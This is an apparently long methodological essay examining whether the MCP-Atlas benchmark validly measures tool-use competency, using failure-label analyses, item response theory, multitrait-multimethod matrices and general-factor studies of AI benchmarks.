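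Altering the data in Scale's own databases would produce several versions of the same MCP-Atlas task, and could also expose remembered answers. A model that solves all five versions of a task probably has a method that works, while one that solves only two may have solved the scored version by luck.

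## What kinds of failure does the score reflect?

Rerunning a task shows whether a failure recurs, but not what went wrong. If one model never opens the right database and another opens it but averages the wrong column, both fail the task, though many people would say only the first was bad at using tools. Bandi and colleagues have diagnosed MCP-Atlas failures twice, with opposite results.

In the first version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the tested model's actions with the reference solution and gave each failed task one of four labels. Averaged over 13 models, 56.7% of failures were in tool usage and 30.3% were in task understanding, which mostly meant stopping before the task was complete. Another 8.5% were poor final answers after correct calls, and 4.5% were logical errors. The most common specific failure was calling no tools (36.0%).

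The May 2026 version covers 20 mostly newer models and has eleven failure labels. Four are about tool calls: making a malformed call, choosing the wrong tool, not using tools, and failing to recover from an error. The other seven, labeled "cognitive", include stopping early, misreading a tool's output, combining correct outputs wrongly (faulty synthesis), and ignoring a condition in the request. This time 63.3% of failures were cognitive and 36.7% involved tool calls.

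### Why did the diagnosis change?

The share of failures blamed on tool handling fell by 20 percentage points, partly because the categories changed. The first version counted "missing tool calls", 6.5% of failures, under tool usage. The new scheme has no such label, and a model that leaves out a necessary call would often count as stopping early, which is classed as a cognitive failure.

GLM-4.5's failure on the advertising task shows how easily the same failure can be classified differently. The model found the paper but not the campaign data, which the first version presents as incorrect tool selection. But the failure fits the new definition of early termination equally well, because that definition gives the example of a model that finds one half of a two-part answer and then stops.

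Better models explain more of the fall. In the first version, the tool-usage share drops by about 3.3 points for every 10-point rise in pass rate. The 13 models passed 32% of tasks on average and the 20 later ones passed 65%, though about 8 points of that increase probably came from the April 2026 rule changes. If the trend held over the remaining 25 points or so, the share would drop by 8 or 9 points. Together with the missing calls, that would account for about 15 points of the 20-point fall. This estimate is rough because the trend may not stay linear and stronger models may miss fewer calls.

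The remaining points could easily come from the judge that assigns the labels. In the first version, the judge agreed with the majority of three annotators on 78% of a sample of 100 failed tasks. Most of the disagreements were over failures that fit several categories. Bandi and colleagues give the example of a missing call that also reflects an incomplete understanding of the task, and the new scheme moved the boundary between these two categories. Scale could measure the effect of the categories directly by having one judge apply both schemes to the same failures.

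The new instructions also require the judge to choose one of the eleven labels, all of which are for faults in the model. There is no label for a mistaken claim in the rubric or a good answer that the scoring judge rejected, so a model that was wrongly marked as failing would still get a label such as "faulty synthesis".

Researchers who test people can study response processes without a judge. *A Representation-Learning Item Response Model for Identifying Behaviorally Important Actions* (2026) analyses logs from PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills in which people solve problems on a computer. It looks for actions that predict a correct response after allowing for the person's ability and the item's difficulty. Some of these actions are trivial because they come right before the answer, while others show how people reached it. In the MCP-Atlas logs, opening the page that holds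 the answer would be trivial in this sense. It would be more informative to see whether a model tries another source after an empty search.

### What does a gap between two models mean?

Shares of failures are hard to compare between models because weak models fail many more tasks. The table shows the first version's figures converted to shares of all 1,000 tasks.

| Outcome | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
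|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 3.4% | 35.6% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Failed: tool usage | 66.2% | 36.1% | 22.5% | 17.9% |
| Failed: task understanding | 21.7% | 20.0% | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Failed: response quality | 5.3% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Failed: logical errors | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 is 58.9 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 48.3 of those points (82%) come from fewer tool-usage failures. It is 8.2 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, but only 56% of that lead comes from tool usage. On these 1,000 tasks, then, weak models trail strong ones mainly because they handle tools worse, while finishing the job and interpreting the results correctly account for a larger share of the gap between strong models. In the May 2026 version, Bandi and colleagues also report that cognitive failures shift from stopping early in weaker models to faulty synthesis in stronger ones.

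When pupils who are just learning English take a mathematics exam in English, the differences in their marks can mostly reflect how well they read the questions. If the same pupils retake the exam a few years later, the differences mostly reflect mathematical ability. Likewise, a ten-point lead on MCP-Atlas in 2026 may reflect a different skill from a ten-point lead in 2025.

Weak models are worse than strong ones at both tool use and synthesis, even though the table shows them losing about the same share of tasks to synthesis. Their tool failures hide how bad their synthesis is, because a model that never calls a tool has no results to misread. If the labels correspond to successive stages, Gemini 2.5 Flash got past tool usage and task understanding on 12.1% of tasks and passed 28% of those, while Claude Opus 4.5 got that far on 68.5% and passed 91%.

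Only the broad pattern in the published shares is safe to use, because the shares are suspiciously smooth. Chance should have disturbed the order somewhere, but the tool-usage share rises at every step down the ranking of 13 models, even between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 Pro, whose pass rates differ by 0.2 points.

### When a model calls no tools

In the May 2026 version, o3 Pro called no tool in 40.1% of its failures, despite strong scores on reasoning tests. That one label covers a larger share of its failures than all four tool-call labels combined do for the average model. o3 Pro failed 55.5% of the 1,000 tasks, including about 223 where it called no tool. If it had used tools on those 223 and passed them as often as the other tasks, its pass rate would have been 57% instead of 44.5%.

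o3 Pro's score may reflect an inability to identify when a tool is needed or how to call one. Alternatively, the model may be able to do both but tend to answer directly unless instructed otherwise, and a line in the instructions might change that default.

Research on smaller models shows that such habits exist and that instructions don't change them selectively. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models tasks that ranged from simple sums to questions about invented events, which nobody could answer without the tool. They varied the instruction in five steps, from making tools mandatory to forbidding them. With a neutral instruction, the models overused tools, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced calls, including on hard tasks that needed them. One Qwen model lost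 2.5 times as much accuracy per call avoided on hard tasks as on easy ones.

Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict which tasks a model would fail without tools, using the model's internal activations from before it wrote anything. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that models know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. A more modest reading is that the activations contain information about how hard a task is, which the model may not use when deciding whether to call a tool.

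*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also defines the need for a tool by what each model can do unaided. On arithmetic questions, models' decisions about using a calculator didn't match their needs in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases.

To test o3 Pro the same way, evaluators could rerun it on the same tasks with an added instruction to check every fact with a tool before answering. If most of the 223 failures became passes, the cause was largely habit. If o3 Pro started making calls but chose the wrong tools or filled in the inputs badly, it lacked skill as well. Other models should get the same instruction, because they might also improve. The evaluators should try several wordings, since *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that small changes in a prompt's format can noticeably change how much a model appears to need a tool. They should also check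 whether o3 Pro still passes the tasks it passed before. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) found that an instruction meant to stop models from relying on a tool for questions outside its scope could also discourage them from using the tool when they needed it.

Even if the failure comes from habit, it could still count against the model, because someone who uses o3 Pro with its default settings gets the wrong answer whatever the cause. For a developer who writes the instructions, the habit is a minor inconvenience, and a score that drops by 13 points because of it understates what the model can do.

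Sometimes the model tries to call a tool, but the call never runs. When Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to reason first about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described the calls it would make without producing a valid one. Soni left two models off the main ToolFailBench leaderboard after neither had a cleanly executed call on tasks that required tools. Several of the models' answers still cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. The software that reads the model's calls may have partly caused the missing calls for one of them.

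### How much can the harness invent?

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) traced most such cases to the harness. He tested 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. All the tools except the calendar always gave the same output for the same input, so he could work out the correct results and write a program that checked the calls, their inputs, any changed records and the values in the answer.

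On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with a simple rule that checked the answer for words from a reference text, and 5.6% with the program. It executed no tool in 94% of these runs. In a related set of runs covering all 13 models, the share of runs with an invented tool result ranged from 0% to 42.5% across models. These rates are lower bounds because the detection rule misses some invented results.

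The harness prompted models to write an action and, later, a final answer. If a model wrote both at once, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 related runs in which a proprietary model executed no tool call. One Qwen model made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native tool-calling interface. MCP-Atlas uses native interfaces, so it should have this problem much less often.

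Another reason not to apply the gap between 63.4% and 5.6% to MCP-Atlas is that Gurram's reference texts described the task, as in "Event deleted", and didn't contain the right answer. A claims rubric contains the actual values, so an answer with an invented temperature would usually fail.

His other main experiment mildly supports scoring by answers. After a model had written its first call, he replaced one input with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, one with the change and one without, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none was rejected as invalid, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Most of these models rarely noticed the mistake and so rarely repeated the call with the right input. A tool error therefore tends to end up in the answer, where a rubric with correct values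 can catch it. However, the models were mostly from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recover more often.

Language-model judges that saw only the vague references detected a rise of only 2.5 points in the same pairs. Gurram had relied on such judges in earlier versions of the paper and withdrew several conclusions after re-scoring the runs. Three human annotators did no better with poor references. They agreed closely with one another, but in the 18 cases where their majority disagreed with the program, the correct tool outputs supported the program 16 times and never supported the annotators. Gurram also found that the benchmark's stored solutions contradicted the user's request in 38% of the tasks he could check. Similar errors could affect the MCP-Atlas diagnoses, because the judge that labels failures treats the reference solution as correct.

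### Do the tasks measure one thing?

If handling tools and synthesizing results are separate skills, some models should be better at one than the other, and models should rank differently on tasks that depend on different skills. Testers check for this by examining a test's internal structure, starting with the results on each item.

The simplest statistic is the item-total correlation, which shows whether test takers who succeed on one item also tend to do well on the whole test. Testers usually leave the item out of the total, since it would otherwise correlate with itself. A common rule of thumb is to be suspicious of an item whose correlation is below 0.2. On MCP-Atlas, a task with a wrong claim in its rubric might have a negative correlation, because strong models give the true answer and fail while a few weak ones make the same error and pass.

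Item response theory goes further and estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a model with ability θ passes a task of difficulty β with this probability:

- P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73%. A two-parameter version multiplies β − θ by the task's discrimination, α, which determines how sharply the chance rises with ability.

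Without item results, one can at least compare groups of tasks. The first version of the MCP-Atlas paper gives pass rates by domain for nine models, including these five:

| Model | Basic | Analytics | Productivity | Financial | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 58.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.8% | 62.1% | 55.4% | 50.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5 | 49.2% | 51.8% | 45.6% | 41.2% | 38.5% |
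| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.5% | 50.9% | 44.8% | 40.5% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 8.8% | 7.4% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

All nine models rank in the same order in every domain. At face value, this suggests that one broad ability accounts for nearly all the differences between them, and that it isn't specific to one kind of tool, such as financial tools. It doesn't show that the ability is tool use, because general reasoning or a tendency to write full answers would produce the same ranking. The domains are also divided by subject, and each requires both tool handling and synthesis, so two separate skills could easily go unnoticed.

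The figures are also too regular to accept without question. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by between 0.7 and 0.9 points in all five domains. The financial domain has only about 120 tasks, so if the two models had different results on only 12 of them, chance would typically move the gap by about 3 points. Weighted by the published share of tasks in each domain, Claude Opus 4.5's five rates average 63.9%, not the 62.3% that the paper reports. The rates may be estimates or smoothed values, and they are weak evidence of a single ability.

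Better data exist for other tool-use benchmarks. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer et al., 2026) collected task-level results from 30 benchmarks, including 108 combinations of model and harness on 2,151 tasks from BFCL. It fitted two versions of item response theory to the collection, one of which allows some tasks to discriminate more than others, and both ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But both versions assume a single ability, so their agreement can't show that there is only one. *Messier* cites another analysis, BenchScope, that found about five times as many dimensions in task-level results as in benchmark totals.

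They also found that function-calling tasks are close to their ceiling. The best result from any system on each task averages 97%, so few of these tasks can still distinguish the best models.

*OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents that program inside a game engine, identifies only seven of its 84 tasks as clearly above the benchmark's median in discrimination, which is how sharply a task separates stronger models from weaker ones. All seven are of medium difficulty, so they mostly separate average models. On a typical task, with a discrimination of 1.96, a 0.2-unit increase in ability, from just below the task's difficulty to just above it, raises the chance of passing from 45% to 55%. On the task with the highest discrimination, the same increase raises it from 21% to 79%.

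An item analysis of MCP-Atlas would have to be cruder, because 20 models are too few for precise estimates. An item whose true correlation is zero could easily show a value anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) had only seven models and used simple correlations instead of the two-parameter model, but it still identified 5 of 30 test scenarios as candidates for removal. The worst tasks in MCP-Atlas would probably stand out too. Bandi and colleagues mention released files of model responses and scores, which could let outsiders run this analysis. To look for separate skills, outsiders would need many more models and item factor analysis, which finds groups of tasks on which results rise and fall together. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes item factor analysis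 as evidence about a test's internal structure.

### Supplying the evidence

An experiment can separate the skills without testing hundreds of models. Evaluators give the model the information it needs, take away the tools and test only its answer. *MOF-VERIFY* (2026), which tests AI on materials science, has a condition like this. The model receives the source documents, is told not to search or use tools, and can answer "Uncertain" if the documents don't settle the question.

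*EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of Earth science tasks, removes one obstacle at a time. Depending on the condition, the model gets the names of the relevant files, the useful kinds of tools, a short plan, or a map of the evidence with intermediate results. The model, budget and scoring stay the same, and no condition reveals the final answer.

For MCP-Atlas, the evidence is already available. Each of the 500 public tasks includes the tool outputs from its reference solution, so evaluators could paste them into the prompt and mark the answer as usual. The results for two hypothetical models might look like this:

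| | Strong model | Weak model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with tools | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| Pass rate with the evidence supplied | 93% | 80% | 13 points |
| Gain from supplying the evidence | 8 points | 40 points | 32 points |

Here, finding the evidence accounts for 32 points of the 45-point gap, and the other 13 remain when both models are given the evidence. If two leading models were 5 points apart both with tools and with the evidence supplied, their leaderboard gap would have little to do with how well they use tools.

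The supplied evidence should be as messy as real tool output. A reference solution contains only the useful results, in the right order, so it also reveals the plan. Evaluators could add results from irrelevant calls and shuffle all the results. They could also have two models each write answers from their own results and from the other's. If both models write better answers from one model's results, that model is better at finding information. A person would need to check tasks that every model fails even when given the evidence, because the claims may be at fault.

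## Does the score agree with other tool-use measures and differ from measures of other abilities?

If the MCP-Atlas pass rate measures tool-use competency, it should agree closely with other tests of tool use (convergent evidence) and less closely with tests of other abilities, such as mathematics or general knowledge (discriminant evidence). Experiments on MCP-Atlas can show which skills its score depends on, but not whether other tool-use tests would rank the models the same way.

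In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that such comparisons can mislead, since two tests may agree because they use the same method, even if they measure different abilities. For example, questionnaires on anxiety and on friendliness might correlate just because some people agree with every statement they read. To address this, Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

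### A worked matrix

Suppose researchers test a large number of models on tool use and factual reasoning. In the tool-use tasks, a model has to find facts with tools. In the reasoning tasks, the facts are in the prompt and the model only has to draw conclusions from them. The researchers score each ability in two ways. For the claims rubric, the model writes an answer and a judge marks it. For the database-state check, the model enters its results in a table with fixed fields, and a program compares the entries with the correct ones. These are the (invented) correlations, with each test's reliability in brackets:

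| | Tool use, rubric | Reasoning, rubric | Tool use, state check | Reasoning, state check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, rubric | (0.95) | | | |
| Reasoning, rubric | 0.80 | (0.95) | | |
| Tool use, state check | 0.55 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| Reasoning, state check | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | (0.80) |

Tool use and reasoning correlate 0.80 when a rubric scores both, but tool use scored by rubric correlates only 0.55 with tool use scored by state check. If the scores mainly reflected the abilities, the two measures of tool use would have the higher correlation. They don't because of a method effect, meaning that the scores also depend on how the abilities are measured. One possible cause is that some models habitually write full answers, which helps them state the claims a rubric requires, wherever they got their facts, but doesn't help them fill in a table for a state check.

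The matrix also gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. The estimate assumes that each score is the sum of independent parts for ability, method and error, that the two methods have nothing in common, and that both measure the ability equally well. Ability then accounts for 55% of the variance, which is the correlation between the two methods' scores for the same ability. Different abilities correlate 0.40 when scored by different methods and 0.80 when scored with the same rubric, so the rubric accounts for another 40%. Error accounts for the remaining 5%.

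Chance errors weaken any correlation, so part of the gap could come from the state checks being less reliable. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without those errors:

- corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

For tool use across the two methods, the corrected correlation is 0.55 / √(0.95 × 0.80), or 0.63. The same correction raises the 0.80 to 0.84, so the gap shrinks only from 0.25 to 0.21, and unreliability accounts for little of it. On the real MCP-Atlas, the correction would hardly matter across all 20 models, because the ranking's reliability with new tasks and runs is at least 0.98. It would matter more for a comparison of the top six, or for a rival benchmark with only 100 tasks.

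### What the existing benchmarks can fill in

Both methods in the example exist. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench scores by the final state of its database, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test of that scorer. A replayed record of a successful run got full marks, and the score fell to zero when the researchers corrupted what the model wrote to the database or made its answer wrong. They also tested the function-call scorer of BFCL, which uses a third method and checks the call itself rather than the answer or the records. Given five versions of each of 400 calls, it accepted every correct call and rejected every faulty one.

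The benchmarks that use different scoring methods also have different content. MCP-Atlas has a rubric and read-only tasks, while τ²-bench has a state check, a simulated customer and records to change. If the two ranked models differently, it would be unclear whether the scoring or the tasks caused the difference. A cleaner comparison would score the same MCP-Atlas tasks in two ways, by having the models enter each required fact in a table as well as writing the usual answer. The reasoning half of the matrix could use the same tasks with the evidence supplied in the prompt.

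Even the simple comparison between benchmarks is hard to make. The three highest-scoring models on the March 2026 leaderboard of *The Tool Decathlon*, whose scripts verify each task, are also on MCP-Atlas:

| Model | Toolathlon | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 76.8% |

Of the three models, GPT-5.4 comes first on Toolathlon and last on MCP-Atlas. We would expect this if GPT-5.4 lost rubric points for leaving out intermediate facts, but it might also be chance, since a lead of 5.8 points on 108 tasks is small. A rank correlation would be meaningless because there are only three models, and Claude ran in Anthropic's own agent software while the other two ran in Toolathlon's default harness.

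On MCPMark, which also checks results by script, GPT-5 at medium effort passed 52.6% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 passed fewer than 30%. The early MCP-Atlas results had them in the same order, at 44.5% and 35.6%, but agreement on one pair of models is very weak evidence of convergence. There doesn't seem to be a published set of scores for τ²-bench, or for tests without tools, that covers the MCP-Atlas models at matching versions and effort settings, so the most direct convergent and discriminant evidence about MCP-Atlas is missing.

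*TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark of Earth science tasks, scores both the final numerical answer and the tool calls behind it. The answer score correlated 0.36 with choosing the right tools, 0.36 with putting them in a sensible order, and 0.19 with filling in their inputs, so it shares at most 13% of its variance with any one of these measures. If the answer score closely reflected good tool handling, the correlations should be much higher. But a low correlation doesn't show which measure is flawed. A model that solves a task by an unexpected route may score badly on its calls and well on its answer, which is the reason Bandi and colleagues gave for not scoring calls.

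### How precise would a correlation be?

Suppose someone runs all 20 MCP-Atlas models from May 2026 on a second tool-use test and finds a correlation of 0.80. Statisticians usually calculate the 95% interval for a correlation r across n models on a transformed scale, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] and the standard error is 1 / √(n − 3). Here z is 1.10 and the standard error is 1 / √17, or 0.24. The interval is 0.62 to 1.57 on the z scale, which converts to correlations of 0.55 to 0.92.

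A correlation of 0.55 would mean that the tests share 30% of their variance, and 0.92 would mean 85%, so the study couldn't distinguish moderate agreement from near-identity. The method effect in the worked matrix would also be hard to detect, because with 20 models the interval around 0.55 runs from 0.14 to 0.80. Fifty models would narrow the interval around 0.80 to between 0.67 and 0.88. All these intervals assume that the models are independent, but models from the same developer are not.

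The choice of models also affects the correlation. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to agree when the tested models span a wide range of release dates, because models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. Its example is METR's time-horizon measure, which covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The 20 MCP-Atlas models differ widely too, so a high correlation with a second test might be little evidence that the two tests agree on the top six.

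### Do AI benchmarks separate abilities at all?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's logic to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They sorted the benchmarks by what each is said to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. After dropping eight with saturated scores or formatting problems, they checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels.

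For most capabilities, they didn't. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as well as they agreed with one another. Summarization was the exception.

The researchers then fitted two item response models to the individual questions in each pair of benchmarks. One gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They tested both on held-out answers using AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. Separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks, so pairing benchmarks with different labels did not increase the gain.

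Their method can detect a difference between abilities when there is one. Models that did well on benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests tended to do badly on those that test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones, and modeling the two as separate abilities raised AUC by 0.062.

They also tested whether a shared label or a shared scoring format better predicted agreement between two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal. When they divided formats into those with a language-model judge and all others, format strongly predicted agreement and the label didn't predict it at all. With three formats (multiple choice, exact match and judge), the label did help, but only about half as much as the format. This matters for MCP-Atlas because judge scoring may produce the kind of method effect shown in the worked matrix. The finding doesn't apply directly to claims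 rubrics, though, because all the benchmarks were single-turn tests without the multi-step tool use of MCP-Atlas, and deciding whether an answer is a refusal is a different task from checking it for a date.

Desai and colleagues also offer a test that the developers of MCP-Atlas could copy. The test subtracts a benchmark's average correlation with its own group of benchmarks from its average correlation with a rival group. For accuracy scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, the average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This may be because a model can miss BBQ's questions through poor reasoning as well as through prejudice. For example, one question says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that the text doesn't say. For MCP-Atlas, the benchmark's own group could be other tool-use benchmarks,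 and the rival group could be reasoning tests without tools. A positive result would be a reason to doubt the name "tool-use competency".

### One general factor

Benchmarks with different labels agree closely because models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. In 1904, Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. Several researchers have used principal component analysis or related methods to look for a similar factor in AI models. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models.

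| Source | Models | Tests | Variance captured by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 standard benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 standard benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | Tasks adapted from human cognitive testing | 39% |

The 90% figure comes from Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Part of it reflects later models being better at everything. When he removed the time trend from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that all ten of its benchmarks were closely tied to a single factor. In *CogBattery* (2026), the first component correlated 0.80 with the logarithm of model size.

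The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first component captures at least 20% of the variance with five tests, even if they are unrelated, but the minimum with 39 tests is under 3%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also estimated many missing scores. Still, the general factor is large in all four analyses. Epoch AI's separate table of benchmark correlations shows the same pattern, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

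A general factor only partly explains models' benchmark answers. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for the answers of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. A structure with one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than the general ability alone (AUC of 0.95 against 0.90). A structure with six unrelated abilities predicted them just as well but fitted the correlations between questions worse.

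### Is there a separate agentic factor?

If tool use is a distinct ability, scores on tests of agents should still correlate after the general factor is removed. Epoch AI found weak evidence of this. The second component in its analysis had positive weights for The Agent Company (office work), OSWorld and OSUniverse (using a computer), and a test in the factory-building game Factorio. It had negative weights for two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

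However, the component was only borderline significant, and the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. A colleague of the analyst said the component was "Claude", hence the title. The component could reflect an ability that any model may have more or less of, or one company's decision to train for agentic work before advanced mathematics and vision. The case for an agentic ability would be stronger if the same tests still grouped together when the analysis was repeated without Anthropic's models.

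Krakauer also saw signs that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The 64% figure comes from four models, and he says the data can't confirm a second factor. His core tests cover knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, so they couldn't reveal a tool-use factor.

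The cause of the general factor matters as much as its size. Epoch AI describes two possible causes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, but developers with enough money improve them all at once. Both worlds produce nearly the same correlations. On the causal view of Borsboom and colleagues, tool-use competency could be a real and separate attribute in a contingent world even if tool-use scores correlated 0.95 with mathematics scores. Training experiments could distinguish the two worlds, because in a contingent world a model trained only on tool calls would improve at little else.

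### Taking out model size

A general factor may be little more than a record of how big the models are. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to deal with this. He used results for 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. An ordinary latent-factor model treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities plus an error for that test:

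- scores = weights × abilities + error

Kearns's "structured capabilities" version lets each ability depend on the logarithm of the model's size. It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores can't fall much below random guessing or rise above 100%.

The average rank correlation between the 19 sets was 0.64. It was 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what size alone would predict, so size accounts for some, but far from all, of the agreement. In the ordinary model, one of the five factors explained 72% of the tests' shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

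The curve, rather than size, seems to explain why the dominant factor disappeared, although Kearns presents the disappearance as an advantage of including size. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size improved the two measures of fit that penalize extra complexity but slightly worsened the measures of absolute fit. The new factors still correlated with size.

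He then tested whether abilities estimated from 18 sets could predict scores on the nineteenth. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement over principal components wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one set of questions about working out when events happened.

Kearns's study is useful for MCP-Atlas mostly for its method, because all of his questions were multiple choice and his factors therefore can't include tool use. Developers of closed models rarely publish model sizes, so an analysis of MCP-Atlas would need a substitute such as release date or estimated capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides a way to estimate capability, used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, that places models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on one scale.

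### Why convergence is easy and discrimination is hard

Suppose general ability accounts for 81% of the variance in each of three tests, two of tool use and one of mathematics. A separate tool-use ability accounts for another 9% in each tool-use test, and the rest is specific to each test. The tool-use tests then correlate 0.90 (0.81 + 0.09) with each other, and each correlates 0.81 with the mathematics test.

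Two tool-use tests with no tool-use ability in common would still correlate at 0.81, so nine-tenths of the 0.90 correlation has nothing to do with tools. Only the difference between 0.90 and 0.81 is evidence that the score measures tool use, and 20 models are far too few to establish that difference. A developer who reported only the 0.90 could therefore make the convergent evidence look much stronger than it is.

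Estimating the general factor from tests without tools and removing it first makes the contrast between tool use and other abilities much clearer. In the example, general ability leaves 19% of the variance unexplained in each test, and tool-use ability accounts for 9 of those 19 points in the two tool-use tests. After general ability is removed, these two tests therefore have a correlation of 0.09 / 0.19, or 0.47, with each other and zero with mathematics. With 20 models, however, the 95% interval around the 0.47 would still run from about 0.03 to 0.76.

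The theory of the construct determines how much a score's correlations with other tool-use measures must differ from its correlations with measures of other abilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes checking that reasoning scores are uncorrelated with theoretically distinct capabilities, such as social intelligence. Almost no pair of AI benchmarks would meet that standard. It would also be wrong for tool use, because planning a sequence of searches takes reasoning, so valid tool-use scores should correlate with reasoning scores. Campbell and Fiske's requirement is more sensible here. Tool-use tests should agree with one another more than they agree with tests of other abilities, even when the scoring methods differ.

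A single model that departs from the overall pattern can also count as discriminant evidence. o3 Pro scores low on MCP-Atlas but does well on mathematics and coding tests, so weak general ability can't explain its low score. But one such model shows only that the pass rate depends on something besides general ability. For o3 Pro, that may be its habit of answering without tools.

### Does the score predict anything outside the test?

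*Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated model ability from nine agent benchmarks. These estimates matched the rankings on four other benchmarks better than plain averages did. The table gives the agreement with each of the four as Kendall's τ, which is 1 when all pairs of models come in the same order and 0 when half do.

| Outside benchmark | Models | τ with the estimated ability | Pairs in the same order | τ with the plain average score |
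|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.87 | 14 of 15 | 0.33 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.81 | 19 of 21 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.77 | About 88% | 0.57 |
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.71 | 18 of 21 | 0.43 |

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* describes these results as convergent evidence. They give some support to the idea that agent benchmarks have something in common, but they don't suggest that tool use is a distinct part of what the benchmarks share. The two benchmarks most directly about tool use, τ²-bench and BFCL, have the highest and lowest values, with two tests of command-line and software work in between. With six or seven models, that order could be due to chance, since the interval for BFCL alone runs from 0.15 to 0.93. The test was also easier for τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, because the nine original benchmarks include τ-bench's airline tasks and a small version of SWE-bench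 Verified.

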